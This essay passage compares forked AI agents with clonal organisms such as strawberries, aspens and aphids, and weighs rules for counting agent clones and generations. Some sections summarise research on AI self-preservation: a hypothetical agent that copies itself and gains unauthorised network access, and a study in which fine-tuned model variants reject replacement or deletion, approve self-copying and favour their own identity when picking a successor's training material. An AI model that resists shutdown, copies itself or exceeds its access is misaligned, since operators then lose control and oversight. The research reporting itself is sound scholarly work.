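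By this standard, a fork with its own memory can be an offspring from the moment it exists, even before it differs from its source. It can also be an offspring if it runs on another model or uses other tools. Godfrey-Smith does not require offspring to resemble their parents closely, because many ferns alternate between the familiar leafy plant and a small, flat one, each producing the other. Forks that share one memory are more doubtful cases. Each can pass its own conversation to a further fork, but a note that one writes reaches them all, so each has less of its own to pass on.

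If a fork counts as a birth, we still have to decide whether the parent survives it. Most fork commands leave the original under its old identifier, so it is natural to treat it as a surviving parent. Copying a directory to two servers is more like a bacterium dividing, since there is no more reason to call one copy the original than the other.

Babcock explains in *The split-body problem* that the number of generations depends on whether the original survives a split. If an organism survives 40 splits, all 40 offspring are one generation away from it. If it and each successor cease to exist when they split, the organisms born at the 40th split are 40 generations away. Similarly, an agent forked nine times has nine offspring if it survives each fork. If each fork instead replaces one agent with two, the founder has only two offspring, and the newest agents in a line forked nine times are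 nine generations away. Ten agents exist in either case. Growth per month, for example, is therefore a better measure for comparing agents than offspring per generation, which depends on the description chosen.

### Whether a fork is only a photocopy

The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter standard for reproduction than Godfrey-Smith does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* presents his idea of a "reproducer" as a generalisation of the "replicator", an older term for something that passes on its structure by being copied. Griesemer defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece that starts an offspring. Some of the offspring's matter must once have been part of the parent, and the offspring must develop the ability to reproduce.

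Babcock notes that ramets meet both conditions. A strawberry's runner is part of the old plant, and the daughter grows until it can send out runners of its own. Babcock uses a photocopier to explain why Griesemer needs the first condition. No paper passes from the original to the copy, so photocopying is production and not reproduction. Copying an agent's files looks much the same, so a fork seems to fail the first condition.

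Godfrey-Smith agrees that offspring usually contain some of their parent's matter, but he denies that natural selection depends on this transfer. His main example is the retrovirus, which evolves even though only its sequence passes to its offspring. He calls this "formal reproduction", because the parent determines the form of its offspring without supplying the material. He accepts that formal reproduction is rare and depends on other things, such as cells, that reproduce in the ordinary way.

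Another example is the LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that multiplies within a genome. The cell makes RNA from it and a couple of proteins from the RNA. The proteins carry the RNA back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome and write a new DNA copy there, while the old copy stays where it was. A fork follows roughly the same pattern, since software reads a record, writes the same sequence somewhere else and leaves the original alone. The transposon also codes for some of the machinery that copies it. Agents on Moltis come closest to this because they can call a tool to fork their own sessions, whereas most agents wait for a person to fork them.

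Prions suggest a limit to this comparison. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same kind to misfold. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a very dubious case of reproduction because it reshapes an existing protein rather than making a new one. Similarly, an operator who loads one agent's notes into another existing agent changes the second agent, perhaps a great deal, but doesn't create a new one.

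Photocopies can evolve only if people copy the copies. An office photocopier usually makes 100 sheets from one master, and nobody copies those sheets. If people did copy them, smudges included, and preferred sheets with certain smudges, those smudges would spread by selection.

Operators can copy agents from a master or make copies of copies. An operator who starts ten agents each morning from the same saved state and deletes them each night is using a master, so the notes the agents write during the day never reach the next morning's agents. An operator who forks the agents that did well, along with their new notes, is making copies of copies. Only the second practice lets differences between agents build up over generations.

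Griesemer's other condition, development, also fits forks badly. A seedling has to grow before it can set seed, but an operator can fork a new copy as soon as it exists. Godfrey-Smith again points to viruses, which evolve even though they hardly develop in the usual sense of the word.

Rinkevich (2000) raises an objection that the retrovirus example doesn't resolve. He argues that a unit of selection must function autonomously and hold together physically, and that it can't be mere information. A virus particle is a physical object, even if it contains none of its parent's matter. A copy of an agent holds together less well, because its files may be on one machine while a model on another works out its next step. An agent clone holds together even less well, because its copies may have no contact with each other. The objection may be a reason to doubt that agents are units of selection, but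 it isn't a reason to choose clones over copies as the units.

Rainey doesn't think today's language models reproduce. He describes them as having "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them and improvements carry over within a continuing system. This describes a model well, but it fits a forked agent less well because each fork starts a separate line with its own later history. Rainey treats AI systems that replicate and vary as a different possibility, and mentions work on agents built on language models when discussing it. Forked agents already have descent in this sense, though most still rely on an operator to decide when they multiply.

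### Starting from one cell

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins defended another way of deciding where an organism begins. On this bottleneck criterion, as Clarke explains it, an organism is everything that grows by ordinary cell division from a stage where the life cycle narrows, typically to a single cell. Each aphid counts as an organism, even if its mother never mated, because it develops from one egg cell. So does each dandelion that grows from a clonal seed. The clone that Janzen treats as one scattered aphid is therefore thousands of organisms by this criterion.

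Strawberries are a harder case because a new ramet grows from a runner with many cells and so doesn't pass through a bottleneck. According to Clarke, Dawkins refused to count everything grown from the original seed as one organism, even though no bottleneck separates the ramets, because runners transmit mutations too well. Their many cells can carry several genetic variants from one ramet to the next, so selection can act inside the plant. Where there is a lot of this mixing, he thought the right unit was the cell.

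A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose 20% of the cells in a plant's growing tissue carry a new mutation. A clonal seed that starts from one of these cells at random has a 20% chance of producing a plant with the mutation in every cell, and an 80% chance of producing one without it. If a runner starts from ten cells at random, the chance that at least one of them carries the mutation is

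1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and the new plant will then almost always be a mixture, like its parent. Seeds turn differences within a plant into differences between plants, where selection among plants can act on them. Runners mostly keep the differences inside.

Growers have preserved one such mixture, the champagne grape Pinot meunier, for hundreds of years. It differs from its close relative Pinot noir by a mutation in one of the three cell layers at the growing tip. The vine is smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. Godfrey-Smith explains that a cutting includes all three layers, so the new vine has the same mixture. Pollen and ovules come from a different layer, so the mutation wouldn't pass into a seed.

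The bottleneck criterion therefore only partly supports counting ramets. It supports counting each aphid, but for strawberries it may favour neither the ramet nor the genet. A botanist can still count strawberry ramets as offspring, because Dawkins was asking what an organism is. Godfrey-Smith points out that genes and chromosomes can evolve by natural selection without being anything like organisms, and ramets can too.

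### Full memories and short summaries

A fork that inherits its source's whole memory, including the mistakes and contradictions, is more like a runner than a seed. An operator can also start a new agent with only a short summary of what an older one has learned. If a very small inheritance is enough to make a bottleneck, then the agent with the summary has passed through one and the full fork hasn't. By that criterion, the agent with the summary would be a new individual and the full fork would be more growth of the old one, even though the full fork is a much closer copy.

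Suppose an agent has 400 notes, eight of them wrong. Every full fork starts with the same eight mistakes. If each new agent instead receives 20 notes chosen at random, it starts with 0.4 mistakes on average, and about two-thirds of such agents start with none. As with the seeds, differences within one agent have become differences between agents, so an operator who kept the agents that worked best could gradually get rid of the mistakes.

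A person or a model chooses what goes into a real summary, so it isn't a random sample, and it may leave out something important or add a new mistake. An egg cell differs from a summary because it normally carries a complete set of genes for building the new body, in a version that came from one cell. An operator might match the egg more closely by picking one of ten copies that have diverged, deleting the other nine and forking the survivor. The next ten agents would each start with the survivor's complete memory.

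It also matters whether the new agents get different summaries. If an operator writes one summary for all ten, they start out alike, and they all get any mistake in it.

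## Where one clone of agents ends and another begins

A botanist can date the start of a genet to the fertilisation of one egg. Agents have no fertilisation, so anyone who counts clones of agents has to choose another event as the beginning. Depending on the choice, the same 33 agents can count as two clones or as 27. At least three events in an agent's history are possible counterparts to fertilisation. All three are inferred from botany, and developers don't use any of them to count agents.

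### Three possible starting points

One possible starting point for a clone is the end of training, when a developer fixes a model's weights. Under this rule, every agent running on those weights belongs to one clone, even if their operators have never heard of each other.

A clone can also be counted from the moment someone first runs a set of weights with a new, empty memory. Under this memory rule, the agent that starts then is a founder, and its clone consists of the founder and every copy descended from it by forking.

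The last candidate boundary is a fork after which the two memories differ. Under this fork rule, each branch becomes a separate clone once it has notes that the other lacks.

Suppose a company uses two models, X and Y. It starts agents A and B on X and agent C on Y, all with empty memories. Over a year, its staff fork these agents and their copies 30 times and delete none, so 33 copies exist: 16 descend from A, ten from B and seven from C. In 24 of the forks, the new copy gets its own memory and soon writes different notes in it. In the other six, the new copy shares its source's memory.

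| Rule | A clone begins when | Clones | Copies in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer fixes the weights | 2 | 26 and 7 |
| Memory | An agent starts with an empty memory | 3 | 16, 10 and 7 |
| Fork | Two memories come to differ | 27 | Mostly one |

The fork rule makes "clone" mean almost the same as "copy", so fitness per clone would be nearly the same as fitness per copy. The rule also ends a clone over one new note, whereas a genet remains one genet through thousands of years of mutation. It doesn't settle whether the original agent's clone survives a fork. If each of the 24 forks ended one clone and began two, the company has had 51 clones, of which 27 remain.

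The training rule has the opposite fault. It groups A and B together although nothing A learns ever reaches B, and it would count a popular model gaining its millionth user as further growth of one clone. It does identify the agents that would all be at risk if the developer withdrew the model. But it can't separate A's descendants from B's, and an operator would need to compare them to find out whether A's notes had helped its copies survive.

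### Common descent and present likeness

Under Harper's developmental definition of the genet, two aspens belong to the same clone if they grew from one seed, while under a genetic definition they do if their genes are alike enough today. The two definitions usually agree for aspens, because two trees with almost identical genes almost certainly grew from one seed.

Gorelick (2012), in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, points out that defining individuals by similarity has an odd result. The offspring of a plant that always fertilises itself would be more likely to count as one individual than the offspring of a plant that crosses with others, merely because the self-fertilised offspring vary less.

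Agents can be alike from the start without sharing descent. A and B have identical weights but no common history as agents, and an operator can also paste the same notes into two unrelated agents. Two forks of A do have a common history, but after a year of separate work they may have few notes in common. A definition based on likeness would therefore have to specify which parts must be alike, and a clone's membership could change whenever somebody edited a file. Such edits can't change membership based on descent, but it depends on someone having kept a record of the forks.

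### What fertilisation does for a plant

Gorelick argues that sex marks the beginning of each new individual. He uses "sex" to mean either meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, or karyogamy, the fusion of two nuclei. An individual is then all the cells, wherever they are, that have arisen by ordinary cell division, or mitosis, from one cell produced by either event. Like Janzen, Gorelick counts aphids born without mating as parts of one individual, and only those produced sexually in autumn as new ones. By his definition, Cabernet franc vines grown from cuttings all over the world are one plant, and Dolly the sheep was the same individual as the ewe whose cell supplied her genes.

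Gorelick starts from Clarke's proposal that individuals are the units produced by whatever limits heritable variance in fitness. Clarke thinks mitosis limits this variance, but Gorelick thinks sex does, because variation builds up through repeated mitosis, most obviously in cancers, and sex reduces it again.

Sex also resets development. Cells carry chemical marks that affect which genes they use, and these marks change as a body grows and its tissues specialise. Around meiosis and karyogamy, the cell largely restores the pattern of marks from the start of the previous generation. The offspring therefore starts young, while its parents go on ageing.

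Gorelick uses this reset to explain why identical twins are two individuals. They come from one fertilised egg, but the reset finishes only after the embryo has split, so each twin completes it separately.

The twins suggest a way to choose between the training rule and the memory rule. If "everything from one fertilised egg" is read strictly, the twins are one individual, much as A and B belong to one clone under the training rule. If a separate fresh start is the test, the twins count as two, and so do A and B, because each began with an empty memory. A full fork gets no fresh start because it inherits its source's accumulated notes. Gorelick gives a similar account of Dolly, who was prematurely old because cloning had skipped the reset.

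Starting an agent with an empty memory does only part of what fertilisation does. In a sexually reproducing plant, fertilisation combines genes from two parents into a new set and begins a new body. For agents, training fixes the weights, the start with an empty memory often comes months later, and nothing routinely combines two parents. An operator could merge the notes of two agents to found a third, which would be closer to fertilisation. But the new agent would then descend from two founders, so the memory rule would also have to specify whether that agent belonged to both clones or started its own.

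An operator could also erase agent A's memory while keeping its name and accounts. If a reset marks the boundary between clones, a new clone has begun even though the number of agents hasn't changed.

Gorelick's account has a drawback even in biology. It treats a population of dandelions that never have sex as one individual. The dandelions still differ from one another, but Gorelick reclassifies those differences as variation inside an individual, and he acknowledges that this redefinition is what leaves asexual species without heritable variance. Someone else could take the same evidence as a reason to count smaller units, since mitosis seems to produce plenty of variation for selection to act on.

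He also limits his definition to eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as plants, animals and fungi. He writes that he has "no idea what constitutes an individual" in bacteria and viruses. Agents also multiply without sex, so his account is more useful for identifying what they lack than for counting them.

### Cuttings, grafts and moved memories

If someone plants a cutting from an aspen in another valley, the new tree still belongs to the old tree's genet, because both trees came from the same seed. Similarly, if a company copies A's whole directory to a customer's server, the copy remains part of A's clone under the memory rule.

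Physical connection is a poor guide to where a genet ends, because parts of different genets can be grafted together. An apple grower usually joins a branch of the desired variety to the roots of another apple tree, and the two grow into one tree that contains parts of two genets by descent. Gorelick notes that aspens from different clones often graft their roots together, and he counts such mixtures as several individuals in one body.

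When an operator moves an agent's memory to new weights, the result is a little like a graft, because its parts have different origins. Zhao and Zhao treat the move as a continuation of the same agent if it meets certain conditions. They write v_I, v_M and v_B for the versions of the agent's identity record, memory and body. A move that changes only what runs the agent must satisfy

v_I(t+1) = v_I(t)

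v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1)

v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)

Here ≤ means that the later memory is a traceable continuation of the earlier one. The memory may grow, but nobody may quietly replace it with an empty one. The weights don't appear in any of the conditions.

In a supervised test, Zhao and Zhao switched an agent from Codex to a Muse-based system and back. The agent completed five of these round trips and five matching runs without a switch, all on the first attempt. This is evidence that its records and unfinished work can survive a change of model, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves the same way on both. The agent stays in one clone throughout under the memory rule but changes clones ten times, once per switch, under the training rule.

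To give that answer, the memory rule should say that a clone begins when its memory begins, whichever weights run it then or later. If a clone began whenever a memory was first paired with a particular set of weights, moving the memory to a model that had not run it before would start a new clone.

Zhao and Zhao draw the line elsewhere. They call running the same saved state twice "replication" and reserve "fork" for creating an independently governed agent with its own identity and private memory. A change in who governs a copy can therefore help make it a new agent, even if its memory is unchanged. Botanists, by contrast, count a cutting as part of the same genet no matter who owns it.

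A Letta user can also run one memory on two models at once. That agent would be split between two clones under the training rule but belong to one under the memory rule. The comparison with grafting is weaker here because both parts of a grafted tree are living tissue with their own genes, while notes do nothing until a model processes them.

The training rule is hard to apply to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, because it isn't clear whether fine-tuning founds a new clone. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned each of five models in five ways, making 25 variants. The originals and variants make up five clones if only the original training founds a clone, and 30 if every training run does.

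Comparing the weights doesn't settle the matter, because Hao and Ho trained a small set of additional numbers for each model. They merged these numbers into the weights of four models, but for the fifth, Gemma, they left the original weights unchanged and loaded the additional numbers alongside them. The memory rule avoids this problem by treating fine-tuning like a somatic mutation, a change within a clone that doesn't start a new one.

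| Case | Training rule | Memory rule | Fork rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to new weights | Changes clone | Same clone | Same clone |
| One memory run on two models | Two clones | One clone | One clone |
| Fine-tuned copy that keeps its memory | Unclear | Same clone | New clone once its notes differ |
| Same weights, no common memory | One clone | Two clones | Two clones |

The memory rule seems the best choice for studying forks, because it follows the notes that forks inherit. It is hardest to apply to agents that start with a summary. If a new agent receives 20 of an older agent's 400 notes, any cut-off for deciding whether it belongs to the older agent's clone or starts a new one would be arbitrary. The training rule would be more useful for a study of which models developers keep in service, because the important differences would be in the weights.

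### Counting minds and legal agents

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed other ways to count AI systems, for purposes unrelated to natural selection. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review attempts to say which entity associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. They take the most detailed list from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked in 2025 what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. He considered four main candidates:

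- The model is the abstract function that its architecture and weights define.
- A physical instance is particular hardware running the model for some period.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers is looking for a conversational partner that lasts the whole conversation and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires. The model doesn't qualify, because it doesn't change as a conversation goes on and its behaviour varies wildly between conversations. Hardware doesn't qualify either, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single chip may handle several conversations at once. Chalmers chooses the thread over the virtual instance because a provider can switch models partway through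 a conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a stronger candidate than the thread, even when the model changes. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores information that its later steps can retrieve. They call the resulting links "attention streams". In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

streams, one for each combination of attention head, layer and earlier token. They argue that these carry much richer connections than the transcript alone. This bears on model changes because a new model normally has to read the transcript and build its own stored information.

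They also defend two views that tie the individual to a persona, a character that a model adopts. One ties it to a persona within a single conversation, and the other to a persona of the model more generally. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits, so a persona may have an identifiable basis inside the model.

Virtual instances and threads are on roughly the same scale as copies, while Chalmers's "model" covers the same agents as a clone under the training rule. None of his candidates matches a clone under the memory rule, as expected from a question about conversational partners. After a fork, a user can talk to either branch and get different replies, so the branches are two partners, even though they share a past that matters to a biologist tracing inheritance.

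In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want a way of counting AIs that the law can use. They imagine a Claude agent that creates 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Some part of the group then gains unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and they ask whether there are 18 Claude agents or one. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the unit that misbehaved.

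The example of twins named Anna and Betty illustrates thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each is satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame for Betty, so the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

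If agents are counted by their goals, ten forks with one shared goal are a single agent, and an unrelated agent that fully shares the goal may be part of it too. Two forks that represent opposite sides in a negotiation are two agents, even if they separated a minute ago. This seems a sensible way to target penalties, but it can't replace descent in a fitness calculation, because an operator can change two agents' goals without changing whose notes each inherited.

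Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run, and expect selection among them. An A-corp that gave control to agents with conflicting goals would waste its resources and eventually fail, so the survivors would tend to have coherent goals. This is selection through persistence, as in Bouchard's account of fitness. It would act on companies, each of which could employ agents from many clones.

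### What models identify with

An agent could also have a view about whether its copies are part of itself, and Arbel and colleagues explain why that view might affect safety. If the instances of a model share goals, each has less reason to resist the end of its conversation, because many others can still pursue those goals. If each instance has its own goals, preserving the model's weights won't remove the instance's incentive to avoid shutdown.

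Hao and Ho tested whether training a model to describe itself differently changes its choices. For each of five open-weight models (gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma), they trained five variants, each to identify with a different thing: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training set for each variant had 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho screened out any dialogue that expressed a preference, intention or value judgment, so that the training wouldn't directly teach the choices they planned to test.

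They then presented each variant with proposals from an operator, such as replacing its parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones. They usually collected 64 responses to each proposal. In their main results, each type of variant rejected losing what it identified with more often than the untrained models did, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, eight for goals and 24 for preferences.

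These figures don't match the paper's rates for the individual models. Averaged over the five models, those rates give increases of about 18 points for weights, 32 for the instance and 43 for the family. Goals show almost no change, and preferences fall by six points, perhaps because the untrained models already rejected changes to their preferences 97% of the time. The published increases are closer to the results of comparing each type of variant with the other four. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that training made the weights, instance and family variants more protective than the original models, but not the goals or preferences variants.

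Other scenarios dealt directly with copies. Hao and Ho told the variants about a separate deployment with the same parameters, memories, goals and preferences, and asked whether it was the same individual. They also asked about shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to another, and about making a copy that would not help with the task. The table gives averages over the five models.

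| Trained to identify with | Called an identical deployment itself | Accepted replacement by an identical one | Accepted replacement by an unrelated one | Approved copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
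| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

A weights variant usually accepted replacement by an identical deployment, where the same parameters would continue to exist, but an instance variant usually refused because its own process would end.

The models differed widely on copying, which the averages don't show. The untrained Gemma approved copying itself 69% of the time and its weights variant only 9%, so training had the opposite effect there. The untrained gpt-oss refused to decide in 28 of 32 responses, which Hao and Ho counted as not approving. They trained each variant only once, and all the results are choices in imagined situations, since no model had the means to copy itself or resist deletion.

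Even if the results held for agents at work, we couldn't use them to decide what to count. Suppose an operator ran a weights variant and an instance variant of the same model and forked each once. The weights variant would usually describe its fork as itself, and the instance variant would not. Yet both forks would start with their source's notes and then write their own, and the operator could delete or fork each one separately. If the count followed these descriptions, Hao and Ho's 150 steps of training could turn one individual into two without anyone making another copy. Ariew and Lewontin objected to a similar result for violets, where stepping on a runner would create a new individual.

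A model's view of itself could still affect selection as a trait. Hao and Ho asked the variants to choose training material for a successor and let them give more weight to one description of identity. On average, each type of variant favoured its own description in 67% to 88% of responses. If real agents had that influence over their successors, a view that encouraged copying might spread, much as a strawberry that sends out more runners may. Researchers would still have to decide whether to count fitness per copy or per clone, just as a botanist has to decide whether to count the strawberry's ramets or its genet.

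An agent's statements about itself may not guide its actions. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose two scores for the persistence of an agent's identity. Both divide the agent's activity into windows of several steps. The weak score is the share of windows in which each part of the identity is active at least once, and the strong score is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step.

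Suppose an agent's context contains its name at the first step of a three-step window, its role at the second and its privacy rule at the third. The window counts towards the weak score but not the strong one. The agent could answer a question about each of these correctly and still never make a decision with all three in its context. Similarly, an agent might reliably say that its forks are part of itself, then delete a fork's files at a step when that idea wasn't in its context.

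Even a perfect strong score wouldn't rule this out, because it requires all the parts to be active together at only one step in each window, and the agent might delete the files at another step.

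## How copies of one agent come to differ

Counting a whole clone as one unit is safest when its parts don't differ in anything they pass on. If every trunk in an aspen grove would produce the same kind of new trunk, the grove's evolution doesn't depend on which trunks die, and a botanist only needs to count the survivors. Janzen's account of dandelions and aphids assumed that the members of a clone are nearly identical genetically. Biologists can now test this assumption by comparing DNA from different parts of a clone.

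### Mutations inside one body

A somatic mutation is a genetic change that arises as a body grows, after the founding egg. Many begin as mistakes in copying DNA when a cell divides. Godfrey-Smith estimates how quickly they build up in a human. He takes an error rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each base (one letter of DNA) at each division, and a genome of about 6 × 10⁹ bases, counting both sets of chromosomes:

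(3 × 10⁻¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁹) = 1.8

An average division therefore adds about 1.8 point mutations, or changes to single bases. If two cells last had a common ancestor 40 divisions ago, each has been through 40 divisions since, so they should differ at about

2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144

bases. Godfrey-Smith warns that he has made the numbers artificially sharp. Estimates of the error rate run from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹, which would give anything from 48 to 480 differences. Most would be in stretches of DNA that don't code for proteins. Some repetitive stretches change much faster, with perhaps 50 new mutations per division, so hardly any two cells in a human body have exactly the same DNA.

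Most of these mutations die with the person, because human eggs and sperm come from a line of cells that separates from the rest early in life. Plants form their reproductive cells late, so their mutations can reach seeds as well as ramets. Pollen from two branches of an old oak may come from cell lines that split hundreds of years ago, and in an aspen clone the split can be thousands of years old.

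A mosaic is a body whose cells differ through mutation, while a chimera contains cells from more than one fertilised egg. Marmosets usually have twins that exchange cells in the womb, so each newborn is a mixture of both. If we counted the twins strictly by descent from one egg, we would still find two individuals, but each would have cells in both animals.

The champagne grape Pinot meunier began as a mosaic, with its mutation in the outermost cell layer, L1. Every cutting carries all three cell layers, so the layers have had separate lines of descent for centuries. An L1 cell in a French vine is more closely related to the L1 cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the cells beside it in the next layer, L2. The last common ancestor of those neighbouring L1 and L2 cells probably lived in medieval France.

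Botanists call Pinot meunier a chimera. Godfrey-Smith points out that, if they mean this strictly, they are treating each cutting as a new individual that starts life as a mixture. If all the vines are instead one genet, that genet is a mosaic. The choice between "chimera" and "mosaic" therefore depends on how one counts plants, so it can't be used to decide how to count them.

The mutation in Pinot meunier affects how many ramets a vine produces, but only because some champagne makers like what its grapes add to the wine. Clarke gives a similar example in *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*. All pink grapefruit come from a single branch of a single tree, discovered in 1906.

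### Aphids and insecticides

Aphids are a fairer test of Janzen's assumption because people don't choose which ones reproduce, as growers do when they take cuttings. *The biological improbability of a clone* (Lushai and Loxdale, 2002) describes a study of a laboratory clone of grain aphids over 32 generations. The researchers tested 344 aphids with markers that show pieces of DNA as a pattern of bands, in which a changed band indicates a mutation. They found 14 mutations. Thirteen were in body cells, so daughters wouldn't inherit them. The other appeared after 14 generations in the germ line, the cells that give rise to offspring.

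Loxdale (2008), in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a 'super-organism'*, reports a much higher figure for grape phylloxera, a close relative of aphids. Researchers followed eight asexual lineages for 15 generations with a more sensitive marker, and 123 of the 156 insects they tested had at least one mutated band. Mutations appeared in every generation. Inherited mutations would tend to build up in particular lineages, but these didn't, so many may have been somatic changes that died with the insect, or errors in reading the bands.

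The number of clones that biologists find in a field also depends on the genetic markers they use. In the peach-potato aphid, one kind of DNA marker revealed about ten times as many clones as protein markers had a decade earlier. Loxdale and Lushai (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, suspect that every member of a clone would prove different if biologists examined enough of the genome.

Loxdale concludes that aphid lineages can't be "evolutionary individuals" in any sense. The mutations alone don't establish this, because a clone defined by descent from one egg can contain any number of them. They become a problem for Janzen if they affect which aphids survive and reproduce. The best evidence that some do comes from insecticide resistance. Highly resistant peach-potato aphids become more common in the growing season, when farmers spray, and rarer over winter. They are sluggish, respond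 weakly to other aphids' alarm scent, and attract more parasitic wasps.

That is good evidence of an effect on fitness, but it comes mainly from comparing resistant lineages with susceptible ones. Competition between clones is consistent with counting each clone as an individual. Evidence against that view would have to include differences that arose among the descendants of a single founder.

The spotted alfalfa aphid reached the United States in the early 1950s, and the whole population probably came from one or a very few asexual founders. An entomologist calculated that 1.7 × 10¹¹ aphids were born in one Californian valley over two seasons. If a given gene mutates once in ten million births, about 17,000 mutations in that gene would have occurred in that valley alone. The aphids soon became resistant to organophosphorus insecticides. The resistance may well have arisen among the descendants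 of one female, though she could also have brought it with her.

Loxdale and Lushai also cite laboratory evidence from a 1980 experiment in which researchers selected aphids within one clone for unusually high levels of carboxylesterase, an enzyme that breaks down insecticides. A later report described changes in the forms of the enzyme in aphids living on artificial food, but other researchers dispute the report, and the food may have caused the changes.

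### Sequencing seagrass and aspen

Sequencing can reveal far more mutations than the older markers could. *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (2020) reports thousands of single-base differences among ramets of eelgrass, a plant that spreads by underground stems. Very deep sequencing of individual ramets also picked up mutations that only some of their cells carried. Purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations, was stronger within ramets than among them. This suggests that some of the mutations affect fitness, but it doesn't show which ones, or how much they make ramets differ in growth rate.

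The "drift" in the title is a process by which chance alone can carry a mutation from one cell to a whole ramet. According to *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, the outer layer of an eelgrass growing tip has about seven to 12 stem cells, and three or four of them give rise to each new module. Suppose one stem cell in ten has a new mutation, and three of the ten, taken at random, found the next module. The mutation has a 30% chance of getting into that module. If it does, it will be in about a third of the new stem cells, where previously it was in a tenth. This happens again with each new module until the mutation is in all the stem cells or none. If it has no effect on growth, its chance of ending up in all of them is

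0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1

or one in ten, the share of cells it started in. A plant that spreads through many-celled runners can therefore still turn differences between its cells into differences between its ramets. It just takes longer than it would through a one-celled seed.

Pando has proved harder to study. DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008), in *"Pando" Lives*, used a handful of genetic markers and found a single genotype across the clone, with 40 others next to it. Pineau, Mock and colleagues (2024), in *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth's Oldest Living Organism, Pando*, then sequenced part of the genome. They collected 184 leaf samples on a 50-metre grid, of which 89 belonged to Pando, and identified 3,942 likely somatic mutations in those.

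Since an aspen root grows only about 15 metres, neighbouring trunks should have more mutations in common than distant ones. Pineau and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between distance and the share of mutations in common across the grove. In a later sample of trunks one to 15 metres apart at two sites, the correlation was −0.1 overall and −0.44 for leaves alone. They suggest that something may stop mutations from spreading between ramets.

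Another explanation is that many of the mutations aren't real. To check their method, Pineau and colleagues sequenced 12 samples eight times each. When they compared the results with their original single readings, they recovered only about 20% of the mutations. In a later version, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth’s largest organisms, Pando*, they accept that they may have missed 80% of the true mutations, or that only 20% of those they detected may be real. In the second case, only about 790 of the 3,942 mutations would be real.

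One reviewer thought the weak link with distance pointed to a large share of false positives, and objected that the team had borrowed its mutation rate from another tree species. The estimate of Pando's age depends on that rate, and it changed from 16,000–80,000 years in the first version to 12,000–37,000 in the later one. eLife's editors called the study useful but the evidence for several main conclusions incomplete. The stronger pattern in leaves is still some evidence that Pando is a mosaic, because random errors wouldn't cluster in space. But the study didn't measure whether any mutation helps a trunk survive or send up new trunks.

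Some mutations may not reach the next ramet. The later version cites work on woodland strawberries in which daughter plants lacked mutations found in their mothers.

### Doubts about selection inside plants

Plants can be full of somatic mutations without much selection among them. Clarke's most persuasive example of such selection is a cultivated maple whose leaves have white edges. The white parts have no chlorophyll, so they make no food. Now and then a bud mutates back to plain green, and its shoots grow better than the rest. These green shoots would take over the tree if gardeners didn't keep cutting them off. The example is persuasive because we know how the shoots differ, why the difference helps them and what happens as a result.

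Clarke's other main example is a patch of goldenrod whose clones are typically 200 to 400 years old and have more than 10,000 ramets each. The plants suit local conditions well, although there has been time for only eight to 25 generations of clones since the last ice age. Whitham and Slobodchikoff argued in 1981 that this was too few generations for sexual reproduction to explain the fit, so ramets must have evolved within each clone. But they inferred this from the shortage of time, and Clarke mentions no specific mutation that spread.

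Other biologists doubt that selection inside a plant has much effect in the long run. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought it could be ignored, because all the cells in a body share a recent ancestor and so hardly vary. Edward Klekowski noted that a harmful mutation can fill one layer of a flowering plant's growing tip and stay there, sheltered from competition with the healthy cells in the next layer. He expected clones to decline slowly as such mutations built up. In a mathematical model by Pineda-Krch and Fagerström, however, layered tips got rid of harmful cell lines quickly, though they kept some mosaics for a long time.

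According to Godfrey-Smith, mosaicism is inevitable in any large, long-lived plant, but it is much more controversial whether it benefits the plant, for instance by presenting insects with a variety of leaves. The maple shows that selection can change a plant from within, but we don't know how often it does so in the wild.

### Chance and memory in agents

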